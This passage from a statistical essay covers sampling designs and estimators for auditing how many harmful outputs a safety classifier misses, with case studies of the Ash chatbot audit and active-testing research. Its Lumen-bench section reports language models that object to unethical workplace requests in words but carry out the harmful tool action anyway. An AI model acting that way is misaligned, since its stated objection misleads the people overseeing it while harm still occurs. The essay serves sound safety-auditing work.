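| Uniform | 1,800 | 17% | 500 | 1,190 | 770 |

In the crowded design, 100 reviews of C have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of finding no failure. About two audits in three find failures only in A and estimate roughly 200 misses. Another 23% also find failures in B, each of which adds 300 to the estimate. The remaining 10% find at least one failure in C, each of which adds 9,000, so almost no audit produces an estimate near 1,190.

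The usual result overstates the classifier's recall. The classifier correctly flagged 1,520 harmful outputs, so 200 misses would mean a recall of 88%, but the true recall is 56%.

Neyman allocation, still based on the old failure rates, puts 1,359 reviews in C. About 26% of audits find no failure there, and those audits report 290 misses on average. But each failure found in C adds only 662 misses to the estimate, so the estimates are usually wrong by hundreds rather than thousands. Uniform sampling is now slightly more precise than Neyman allocation, because the score no longer helps to separate B from C. No design with 2,000 reviews does well here, since a 95% chance of finding even one failure in C would take about 3,000 reviews of C alone.

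### Four problems that people call bias

Skipping C biases the estimate, meaning that its average over many audits is wrong. A larger sample doesn't help. Even if reviewers read all 100,000 outputs in A and B, they would count 290 misses and leave out the 900 in C. An audit also leaves out any misses among outputs that never reach the sampling list, such as conversations that users deleted before the draw.

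Missing or incorrect weights are a different problem. If reviewers in the crowded design find 32 failures and the auditor treats the 2,000 reviews as a simple random sample, the auditor will estimate 16,000 misses. This mistake is easy to fix if the auditor logged the inclusion probabilities, because the reviews are sound.

Analysts sometimes trim the weights, which means capping the largest ones. Datta and Polson mention this as one proposed improvement on weights taken straight from the design. In the crowded design, a cap of 1,000 would cut the standard error from 2,850 to about 360, but it would also lower the average estimate from 1,190 to 390. A defensive mixture also limits the weights, but it does so by changing how outputs are sampled, so the estimate stays correct on average.

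With correct weights, the crowded design is unbiased, but its estimate is too low in about 90% of audits. The estimates average out to the true value only if the operator keeps every result. If an operator audits every month and dismisses the rare month with 9,000 extra misses as a fluke, the remaining months average 290, the same as if nobody had sampled C.

The crowded design's typical error is 2,850, which is even worse than the error of about 910 from skipping C. But the 100 reviews in C can find a failure there, and they support an upper bound of about 27,000 misses, which is very high but true.

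The last problem is that the confidence interval is too narrow to reveal the other problems. When reviewers find 32 failures in A and none elsewhere, the usual formula gives a standard error of 32 and a 95% interval of 137 to 263. Over many crowded audits, such intervals would contain 1,190 only about 13% of the time. *Biased-sample empirical likelihood weighting* (2021) reports a milder version of this problem. In its simulations with very unequal probabilities, standard intervals around the weighted estimate contained the true value in 76% to 79% of samples. Intervals based on resampling contained it in 85% to 87%, but in one setting their average length was over 6,000, compared with 1.6 for the standard intervals.

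Only the first of these problems makes it impossible to recover C's misses from the data. For the others, an auditor can correct bad weights afterwards, reduce the variance by reviewing more of C, and widen the interval to allow for an unseen failure with the largest weight.

### Basu's objection

An estimator that is right on average and wrong nearly every time was the target of Debabrata Basu's 1971 story about weighing one circus elephant to estimate the weight of a herd of 50. If Sambo, whose chance of selection is 99/100, weighs y_S, and the others, with a chance of 1/4,900 each, weigh y_j, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate averages

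$$\frac{99}{100}\cdot\frac{100}{99}\,y_S + \sum_{j}\frac{1}{4900}\cdot 4900\,y_j = y_S + \sum_j y_j,$$

which is exactly the weight of the herd, even though no single draw gives an estimate anywhere near it. In *The Circus Example*, a copy of the story, the statistician defends the estimator by its theoretical properties and then loses the job.

Basu's point was that the owner has to act on the one elephant actually weighed, so a guarantee about the average over all possible draws is little help. An operator with one crowded audit is in the same position.

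The circus result can fairly be blamed on the statistician's terrible design, and the same criticism applies to the crowded design. Horvitz–Thompson weighting works well when units with larger values have proportionally larger inclusion probabilities, and the circus probabilities have almost nothing to do with the elephants' weights. But the owner could see that the elephants were all roughly the same size, while the auditor can't see the failures in C, so a design may look sensible given everything the auditor knows and still be poor. Even without extreme probabilities, the estimator can have a large variance, as in a survey described in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026), where no region has a particularly small chance of selection.

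Another reply is to use a ratio estimator such as the Hájek estimator, which solves the problem for the circus but not for the audit. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* explains that the Hájek estimator and the other standard alternatives all work by cancelling part of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's randomness. In the circus example, nearly all the randomness comes from the sampling weights, because the elephants are alike. *Worth Weighting?* notes that the Hájek estimator has no bias when every unit has the same value.

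The audit's estimate varies depending on whether reviewers happen to find a failure in C. Dividing by the sum of the weights can't remove that variation. With fixed numbers of reviews per stratum, the weights already add up to one million, so the Hájek estimate is still about 200 in most audits and about 9,200 in a few.

### Model-based estimation and its risk

The circus owner's plan to multiply Sambo's weight by 50 gives a model-based estimate. It relies on the assumption that the other elephants resemble Sambo, not on how Sambo was chosen. Richard Royall and colleagues made the general case for this approach in the 1970s.

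For an audit, the auditor would fit a model to the reviewed outputs, use it to predict a failure probability p_i for every unread output, and add up the predictions:

$$\hat U = \sum_{i\ \text{unread}} p_i.$$

No single failure can then add 9,000 to the total. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, tested this method in 450 simulated legal-style reviews covering 45 categories of news articles. In such reviews, software determines when lawyers have found enough of the relevant documents. To estimate recall, they used predicted counts even for documents already read, so that the model's errors would partly cancel. Among methods that need no separate random sample, their rules came closest to the target recall, averaged over five targets.

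However, the model usually predicted too many relevant documents among the unread ones in categories that were easy for it to classify, and too few in hard categories. At a recall target of 90%, it undercounted the last few relevant documents, so estimated recall was too high and the review stopped too early.

Yang and colleagues also compared the methods in a category where about 0.2% of documents were relevant. Random samples came much closer to the best stopping point, but getting a sample with 20 relevant documents required reading about 9,400. They recommend random samples when someone needs a statistical guarantee.

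The failures in stratum C are a hard category in this sense. A model that relies on the score would predict a rate of 0.01% there and a total of 380, and reviewing more outputs in A and B would only make that total look more certain. The estimate is stable, but it can be off by 810 and nothing in the results would show the error.

Datta and Polson examine Bayesian compromises, including a hierarchical model in which each group's estimate also draws on data from the other groups. In the audit, such a model would pull C's estimated failure rate towards B's. That would help here, because the two rates are equal. In the original example, where B's rate is ten times C's, it could produce an estimate of as many as 900 misses in C when there are only 90. With 100 clean reviews in C, the auditor can't tell from the data which of these situations applies, so the estimate depends mostly on the model.

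### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

*Beyond Simulations* shows how these issues arise in a real audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm risk. The chatbot is supposed to offer crisis resources, such as a helpline, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with the same information. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure if clinicians confirmed a risk and neither safeguard had provided resources.

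An LLM judge rated 20,000 randomly drawn conversations four times each, half of them from September 2025 and half from December. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
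| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources provided | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed at least 80 conversations with a real risk, and the chatbot provided resources in 77 of them. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The judge had flagged one in three of four runs and the other two in all four, so all three would have met December's stricter threshold. The researchers raised the threshold because the September rule produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reading.

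The paper's main failure rate is 3 out of 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. That denominator mixes two thresholds. Counting only conversations flagged in at least three runs gives 3 out of 482, or 0.62%. The 800 also include 456 that the classifier had caught, which by definition could not be failures. Among the 344 that clinicians read, the rate was 0.87%. All these rates apply only to flagged conversations, not to conversations in general.

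To learn about conversations below the threshold, the researchers looked first at the 318 from September that the judge had flagged once or twice. None was a failure, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/318, or 0.94%, on their failure rate. This supports the decision to raise the threshold. If December had about as many such conversations, and they were similar, the new rule probably missed no more than three failures among them.

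Clinicians read only 276 September conversations, including the three failures, so at least 45 of the 318 went unread and must have been caught by the classifier. These count as successes for the system as a whole, and the 0.94% bound is valid for the whole system, but it is less informative about conversations the classifier did not catch. If the classifier caught 70% of the strongly flagged conversations in September, as it did in December, clinicians read about 200 of the 318, and the bound for those is 1.5%.

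The judge did not flag most of the other conversations, and the main evidence about them is a random sample of 600 from the full 20,000. Clinicians read the sample blind and found no failures. This gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, which would be 100 failures among the 20,000 conversations. In the terms of the worked example, the researchers checked the suspicious stratum completely, found three failures, and sampled everything else with a weight of about 33. The estimate is therefore 3, and the upper bound is roughly 3 plus three times 33.

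The researchers tried to narrow this range using the judge's sensitivity. Clinicians found a real risk in six of the 600 conversations, and the judge had flagged all six, which gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of 54.1% to 100%. Dividing the three known failures by these two values gives between 3 and 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations, which is far more reassuring than a range that goes up to 100.

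Six cases are too few to support that conclusion. A judge that caught only 70% of risky conversations would still catch six out of six about 12% of the time. Based on the random sample, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved a real risk. With a sensitivity of 54%, the judge would have missed about 90 of those.

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation assumes the judge catches failures as readily as other risky conversations. The chatbot had provided resources in all six cases, so none was a failure, and the six cases provide no direct evidence about the judge's sensitivity to failures. The judge may well also miss language that was too indirect for the chatbot and the classifier to recognise.

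*Beyond Simulations* warns that a random sample of 600 may miss rare but serious kinds of failure, and that the audit covers only users who had agreed to share data for research, so other users had no chance of selection. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which is another reason to rely more on the blinded random sample than on the other figures. Without those 600 reviews, the audit could not have put an upper limit on failures in the 96% of conversations that fell below the judge's threshold.

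### Two disagreements in Lumen-bench

In the Ash audit, reviewers found nothing in the thinly sampled group. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) found two cases in theirs, and those two dominate the result. They gave 30 language models unethical workplace requests and tools for carrying them out. They measured, among other things, how often a model refuses or objects in words but performs the harmful action anyway. An LLM judge classified 16,822 responses in which a model had made a substantive tool call, and put 8.57% of them in this category.

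To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled a sample of 83 responses, stratified by the judge's label, without knowing which model had produced them. The last column of the table is each group's share of all responses multiplied by the proportion that the researcher labelled "objected but acted".

| Judge's label | Share of all responses | Checked | Objected but acted, according to the researcher | Contribution to the estimate |
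|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 86.19% | 24 | 2 | 7.2 points |
| Objected but acted | 8.57% | 21 | 14 | 5.7 points |
| Used the tool to warn or report | 4.07% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1.17% | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 83 | 16 | 12.9 points |

Without weights, the estimate would be 16 out of 83, or 19%. With weights it is 12.9%, and more than half of that comes from two responses. Each of the two stands for about 600 responses, while each of the 14 in the second row stands for about 70. If the researcher had labelled one of the two differently, the estimate would have been 9.3%. One more disagreement in the same group would have made it 16.5%.

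The 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 24.1%. Bonás and colleagues attribute its width to rare disagreements that receive large weights. They treat the result as a sensitivity check on their figure, because it depends on the assumption that one person's labels of Portuguese responses also describe the judge's errors in four other languages.

A wide interval is the better outcome here. If the true disagreement rate in the first row is 2 in 24, a sample of 24 would contain no disagreements about one time in eight. The estimate would then be 5.7%, and the same method would produce an interval of roughly 4% to 7%. This result would look much more precise, even though 24 checks without a disagreement are still consistent with that group adding about ten more percentage points.

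The checks were also poorly distributed for estimating this one quantity. The first group has 86% of the responses but received 29% of the 83 checks. Using the rates the researchers found, Neyman allocation would have given it about 71 checks and lowered the standard error from about 4.9 percentage points to 3.1. But the researchers also wanted to know how reliable each of the judge's labels was, and that required checks in every group.

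### Warning signs

An auditor can calculate how much each failure contributes to the estimate by recalculating it without that failure. If reviewers in a crowded audit find a single failure in C, that failure supplies about 98% of the estimate, which drops from 9,200 to 200 without it. Reporting both figures shows readers that the estimate depends on one output. But this check only works after reviewers have found a heavily weighted failure, and in 90% of crowded audits they find none.

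A simpler check, which works in every audit even if it finds no failures, is to compare the largest weight with the estimated total. In the usual crowded audit, an output in C has a weight of 9,000 and the estimate is 200, so finding one failure in C would raise the estimate to 9,200, or 46 times as large. In an audit with Neyman allocation and four failures in A, the largest weight is 662 and the estimate is 190. One more failure with that weight would make the estimate about 4.5 times as large, which is still a warning, but a much milder one.

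If the design reserves some reviews for uniform sampling, the auditor can also compare that subsample with the full estimate. Suppose a quarter of the 2,000 reviews are sampled uniformly, and about 450 of those fall in C. The chance of finding at least one failure among the 450 is only about 4% if the failure rate in C is 0.01%, and 36% if it is 0.1%. Finding one is therefore a good reason to doubt the assumed rate, but finding none is weak reassurance because it is the more likely result at either rate. Combining six monthly audits makes the comparison more useful, because the chances rise to 24% and 93%.

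The operator can also learn from failures found outside the audit by looking up the score of every harmful output that appears in a complaint, a news story or an internal investigation. If eight out of ten of these incidents came from C, that would be surprising if C contained 24% of all misses, as in the original example, but expected if it contained 76%. Incidents are not a random sample of failures, so they can't provide a new estimate, but they can show that the score misses a kind of harm the auditor had assumed was rare.

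A large gap between the weighted estimate and a model-based one is also worth investigating. It may mean the model is wrong about C, or just that reviewers happened to find a failure there.

### Following up a surprising failure

When reviewers find a failure in C, a second reviewer should confirm it before anyone acts on the estimate. If the second reviewer agrees, the auditor should keep the failure at full weight even if the result looks implausible, since removing it or reducing its weight for that reason would make the estimate too low on average.

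The next step is to draw a fresh random sample from C. One failure in 100 reviews suggests a rate of 1%, but a rate of 0.1% could easily have produced it too. Another 1,000 reviews would find about ten failures if the rate were 1%, about one if it were 0.1%, and most likely none if it were 0.01%. A sample of that size can therefore distinguish 9,000 missed failures in C from 900, but it is too small to distinguish 900 from 90.

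Estimates will be too low on average if the auditor orders the extra reviews only after finding a failure in C, and then replaces the alarming estimate with the new one. The corrected audits average 1,190, as they should. But the other 90% of audits found nothing in C, received no follow-up and still average 290, so the average over all audits would be only about 376. Each correction is reasonable on its own, but together they remove the rare high estimates that had balanced the many low ones.

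The auditor can avoid the trap by scheduling extra reviews of C regardless of what the first sample shows, or by publishing the follow-up as a separate figure beside the original estimate. The auditor can also use the follow-up to plan the next audit, either by moving reviews into C or by dividing C according to a variable that predicts errors better than the score does. For example, if the failure in C came from a topic outside the classifier's policy, that topic could become its own stratum.

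Most crowded audits will never find a failure in C to follow up, so the report has to show the gap another way, most clearly by giving the results for each stratum. A total of "about 200 missed failures" hides how little anyone knows about C. It is more useful to report that reviewers found 32 failures in 1,600 outputs near the threshold, which suggests about 200 there, and none in 100 low-scoring outputs, which is compatible with anything from zero to about 27,000.

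## Choosing outputs with a predictive model: active testing

In the designs so far, the auditor sets the sampling rates before anyone reviews an output. In active testing, the predictions of a model called the surrogate determine each output's chance of selection, and reviewers' labels can change those chances during the audit.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, set out the procedure for testing any machine-learning model on a pool of unlabelled items:

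1. Train a surrogate to predict the correct label of every item in the pool.
2. From these predictions, calculate the loss to expect on each item. The loss is a number for how badly the tested model did on that item.
3. Draw an item at random, giving items with a higher expected loss a higher chance, and record the chance.
4. Have a person label the item, and calculate the actual loss.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if that is worth the computing time, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
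6. Estimate the average loss over the whole pool from the weighted losses.

### From loss to missed failure

When the aim is to measure accuracy, the loss is 1 if the tested model was wrong about an item and 0 if it was right. A harm classifier has treated every unflagged output as harmless, so its loss is 1 for a missed failure and 0 for anything else. The average loss is then the miss rate among unflagged outputs, and multiplying it by the number of outputs gives the total number of misses. Kossen and colleagues' sampling rule for accuracy becomes

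$$q(i) \;\propto\; 1 - \pi(\text{harmless} \mid x_i) = \pi(\text{harmful} \mid x_i),$$

where q(i) is the chance of drawing output i next and π is the surrogate's probability.

An auditor should not use this rule unchanged, because it samples in proportion to the predicted failure rate, which was no more precise than uniform sampling in the worked example. Kossen and colleagues start from an ideal surrogate that predicts every loss exactly. Sampling with it would draw only missed failures, and each draw would give the exact total. They then replace the unknown loss with its expected value. This changes little if the surrogate's predicted probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, but in an audit even the suspicious outputs may have only a 2% chance of being harmful. It is then better to sample in proportion to the square root of the predicted probability, as it was for strata.

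The square root also reduces the effect of a bad prediction. If the surrogate's prediction for a failure is 100 times too low, the failure's weight is about 100 times too large under the proportional rule but only about 10 times too large under the square-root rule.

The choice of surrogate matters as much as the rule. If the auditor uses the audited classifier as its own surrogate, active testing becomes sampling by score. Kossen and colleagues advise against this because the surrogate's predictions would always match the classifier's. They make an exception when computing power is scarce and the classifier's uncertainty is trustworthy. Otherwise, they suggest using a different type of model as the surrogate, and they found that random forests can help evaluate neural networks.

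### Weights for draws that depend on earlier labels

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator needs each output's inclusion probability. In an adaptive audit, that probability depends on how reviewers would have labelled outputs in draws that never happened, so nobody can calculate it.

Combining the chances along the path the audit actually took does not solve the problem. Suppose a design can draw the same output twice, and a certain failure has a 50% chance of entering the first batch. If reviewers find it, the retrained surrogate ranks it near the top and gives it a 90% chance in the second batch. If they don't, its chance there is 10%. The calculated inclusion probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 95% in the first case and 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% in the second. On average, the failure then counts as

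$$\frac{0.5}{0.95} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.55} \approx 0.62$$

of a failure instead of one, because finding it lowers its weight.

The auditor knows the chance of each draw, given the draws before it. If every draw can pick any output, dividing the result of a draw by its chance gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of failures. Without replacement, later draws cannot pick outputs already reviewed, so the same calculation estimates only the failures that remain.

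Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct for this by adding back the failures already found. If y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, draw m gives the estimate

$$\hat T_m = \frac{y_{i_m}}{q_m(i_m)} + \sum_{t<m} y_{i_t}.$$

Each of these estimates is right on average, but a plain average of them gives early draws too much influence. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combine them with weights that even out the draws. For n reviews from N outputs, the result is

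$$\hat T = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\,y_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m(i_m)} - 1\right).$$

They call this the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. With uniform sampling every v_m is 1, and it reduces to the ordinary estimate.

A pool of four outputs illustrates the correction. P and S are failures, Q and R are harmless, and the auditor reviews two of the four. The first draw picks P with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. If q is the probability of drawing a given output, a failure on the first draw counts as 2/3 + 1/(3q), which is 1.33 for P and 2.67 for S. A failure on the second draw counts as 2/(3q). Since each remaining failure is drawn with probability q, it adds 2/3 on average, whatever probabilities the surrogate assigns for that draw.

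| First output drawn | Chance | Counted on first draw | Average from second draw | LURE estimate | With simple weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (failure) | 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| S (failure) | 1/6 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Q or R (harmless) | 1/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | | 2.00 | 1.67 |

The last column leaves out the failures already found, so its average is below the true total of 2.

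This error is small in a large audit. Simple weights give an estimate that is too low by about half the number of failures found, or two or three out of 380 in the worked example. A much larger error occurs when the auditor adds reviews to a stratum only after finding a failure there, then treats the final number of reviews as if it had been planned. The estimate is then too low on average, as with the follow-up reviews of stratum C.

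LURE requires the total number of reviews, n, to be fixed in advance, because n appears in every weight. Every unread output must also keep some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the surrogate gives a group no chance, the estimate falls short by exactly that group's share of the loss, as it does when an auditor skips a stratum. They avoid this by drawing uniformly with a small probability and following the surrogate otherwise, which is a defensive mixture.

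### Early methods for rare classes

Three papers from 2020 and 2021 adapted the sampling to rare positives. The models they tested are now old, but the statistical problem is the same.

Marchant and Rubinstein (*Needle in a Haystack*, 2020) update the sampling probabilities in batches. They sort items by classifier score into 256 bins, using the Dalenius–Hodges rule, and link the bins in a tree so that a label in one bin also shifts the estimates for its neighbours. They sample with replacement, so simple importance weights remain valid.

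The experiments used seven datasets, including pairs of product records that might describe the same item, card fraud and insurance claims. The most unbalanced dataset had 676,267 pairs of product records from Amazon and Google, of which about one in 3,400 was a true match. The baselines were uniform sampling, proportional stratified sampling, importance sampling with fixed selection probabilities, and an earlier adaptive method. The methods estimated the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive.

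After 2,000 labels, the new method had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on six of the seven datasets. On another product dataset, with one match per 1,075 non-matches, uniform and proportional sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured likely matches. Fixed importance sampling did about as well as the adaptive methods wherever the classifier's scores were already accurate, so most of the reduction in error came from sampling unequally.

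Marchant and Rubinstein's formula contains the square root when an item's label is uncertain. For items with one fixed label, they sample in proportion to the predicted probability, because their model eventually learns every label. An auditor's model won't learn every label if the auditor reads only 2,000 of a million outputs.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) used even fewer labels. Its method alternates between recalibrating the classifier's scores with the labels so far and using the new scores to choose the next batch, which is twice as large as the last. It was tested on image classifiers for ImageNet, where a typical category covers one image in 1,000, and for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs where a typical category has about 20 images out of 96,000. The method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. With 100 labels,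 it could estimate F1 with a variance of 0.005, compared with 0.003 for a random sample of 50,000 images.

Part of this gain comes from ignoring low scores. The method first samples only from the highest-scoring items and widens the range with each batch. Batch i comes from the top N items, where N is 3(i + 1) times the number the classifier flagged. If the classifier in the worked example flagged 2,000 outputs, the first batch would come from the top 12,000, which are the flagged outputs and stratum A. The eighth batch, which uses up a budget of 2,000 labels, would reach only the top 54,000. Stratum C would never be sampled, even if it contained 900 misses instead of 90.

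Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may undersample false negatives, and they find that the lower variance far outweighs the bias. That tradeoff is reasonable for estimating F1 when nearly all positives score high, but an audit of unflagged outputs is meant to find the positives that score low.

*When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) addresses a problem closer to the audit's, which is estimating how many relevant documents reviewers have not yet read. The system ranks the documents, samples mostly from the top of the ranking, retrains on the new labels and re-estimates the total number of relevant documents. Reviewers stop when they have found a target share of that total.

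The sampling chance is proportional to log(N/rank). In the worked example, this would put about 112, 548 and 1,340 of 2,000 draws in strata A, B and C, fairly close to the 211, 430 and 1,359 under Neyman allocation. Within C, however, the chance falls steadily to zero for the last-ranked output, so an auditor would need to mix in some uniform sampling.

The test collections were medical abstracts (about 2% relevant), emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida (0.35%) and emails from the energy company Enron (0.15%). With a target of 100% recall, the system found at least 99% of relevant documents in every collection, but reviewers had to read 63% to 66% of the abstracts, 78% of the Bush emails and 83% of the Enron emails. Li and Kanoulas say the email figures are high partly because memory limits forced them to split those collections and train a new ranker for each part. Another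 method, which stops when relevant documents become scarce, found 96% of the relevant Bush emails after reading 1.6% of the collection, but it doesn't estimate how many relevant documents remain.

With targets of 80% or 90%, the system underestimated the total. Li and Kanoulas attribute this to unstable early estimates when relevant documents are rare. Two features of the method probably contribute. First, their proof that the estimates are unbiased assumes that the batches are independent, but each batch depends on earlier labels. Their preferred version also combines chances along the path, as in the 0.62 example. Second, the stopping rule makes reviewing more likely to end when the estimate happens to be low.

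### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and keep the surrogate fixed, so it has to process the pool only once. They also use surrogates much smaller than the tested model, such as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to test a 70-billion-parameter one.

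On four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, LURE's squared error was 32% lower than random sampling's in the median case. Random sampling would need roughly 50% more labels to achieve the same reduction. Gemma 3, a surrogate from a different model family, was particularly efficient for testing Llama models on a harder set of exam questions.

An auditor runs an audit only once, so Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses and measuring how much the average varies. Their approximate 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% in most runs with at least 100 labels.

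When failures are rare, this check usually underestimates the error, as the Poisson bootstrap does, because resampling cannot produce a failure that reviewers did not find.

Wrong labels caused the method's clearest failure. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate did poorly when testing a model of the same size. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 sentences where the tested model most confidently disagreed with the official label and found that 75% of those labels were incorrect. Removing 136 suspect sentences solved the problem. In an audit, such errors would count harmless outputs as misses, especially where the surrogate predicts no harm.

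Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, turn from individual weights to strata. They test models that write out full answers. A smaller surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method groups the answers by meaning. Questions on which the surrogate always gives the same answer form one stratum, and the rest are divided into four by how much the answers vary. The number of labels per stratum follows

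$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where p_h is the surrogate's average consistency in that stratum. People then label a random sample from each stratum. The labels never change the design, so ordinary stratified weights are correct.

| Benchmark | Labels with uniform sampling | Labels for the same precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
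| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. In one set of tests, the squared error was 83.7% of uniform sampling's, close to the 82.8% achievable with perfect knowledge of each stratum's variance. Two versions of Berrada and colleagues' method, adapted to written answers, did not beat uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the individual weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model. Strata average out such mismatches because every question in a stratum has the same weight.

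The paper's formula needs changing before an auditor can use it for rare failures. It adds a constant of 0.75 to a square root that is never more than 0.5, so the sampling rates stay within a factor of 1.7 of each other. With the true failure rates from the worked example in place of p_h, the strata would get about 23, 184 and 1,792 reviews, and the standard error would be 416, only slightly lower than the 436 from uniform sampling. The constant would have to be closer to 0.01, the size of the square root in stratum C.

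Neither of these studies tested failures as rare as those in a safety audit. The rarest class in Berrada and colleagues' data was hate speech, which made up 11% of sentences, nearly 300 times the miss rate in the worked example. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a single wrong answer is 0.5% of the pool. The older studies included positives as rare as a safety audit's failures, but they counted all positives, including the high-scoring ones that the classifier had caught. A saving of 20% to 30% on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what an auditor would save on missed failures.

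Importance sampling can also generate new outputs instead of selecting them from a log. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They alter the model's internal activations so that it answers harmfully more often, generate answers from the altered model, and weight each by how probable it was under the original model relative to the altered one. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The method needs the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. It estimates what a model might say in response to chosen prompts, whereas an audit of unflagged outputs counts harmful answers that the model gave to real users and the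 classifier missed.

### When to adapt and when to fix the strata

Adapting to labels helps only if the labels improve the surrogate early enough in the audit to affect which outputs are reviewed. In the worked example, Neyman allocation finds about five misses in 2,000 reviews, so halfway through the audit the surrogate would have two or three misses to train on.

Even perfect learning would gain little. A guess for stratum C that is four times too low raises the standard error only from 296 to 312, so adaptation could lower it by at most 16. A guess 100 times too low raises it much more, but the audit then includes so few outputs from C that it has about a 3% chance of finding a miss there to learn from. If C contains 900 misses, knowing all the failure rates from the first review would reduce the standard error only from 790 to 731.

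A better surrogate can improve the estimate more than adaptive sampling does, even with a fixed sampling plan. Suppose a second model puts half of C's 90 misses in a group of 10,000 outputs. Making that group a fourth stratum, with Neyman allocation, lowers the standard error from 296 to 251. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend it finding a model whose errors differ from the classifier's.

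If the surrogate shares the classifier's blind spot, adaptation can make the audit worse. Reviewers read a few outputs in the neglected region and probably find nothing. The surrogate then predicts with more certainty that the region is safe, so fewer later draws come from it. The audit becomes more like the crowded design, unless a fixed share of uniform sampling keeps some draws in the region.

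Fixed strata also make it easier to commit publicly to a design. The auditor can publish the boundaries, the number of reviews and the random seed before the draw, and anyone can check the weights afterwards. An auditor can publish an adaptive procedure too, but checking it means recreating every version of the surrogate and the order in which every label arrived. Adaptive reviewing is also harder to organise, because each batch has to wait for the previous one, including any second reviews. A reviewer who confirms a failure and then receives a run of similar outputs can also guess what the system predicts.

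Adaptation makes more sense when labels are plentiful and quick to get, failures are not too rare, and the starting scores are poor. Pinterest's LLM labels at least 10,000 items a day in each policy area, which would give a surrogate far more labels to learn from than 2,000 human reviews.

An auditor with a small budget can get much of the benefit of active testing by adapting between audits. The auditor keeps each month's strata and sampling rates fixed from the draw to the final estimate, then uses the labels to help set the next month's. After a year of 2,000 reviews a month, reviewers in the worked example would have found about 57 misses in total and read about 16,000 outputs from stratum C. Among those 16,000, they could expect to find one or two misses if C held 90 misses, and about 16 if it held 900.
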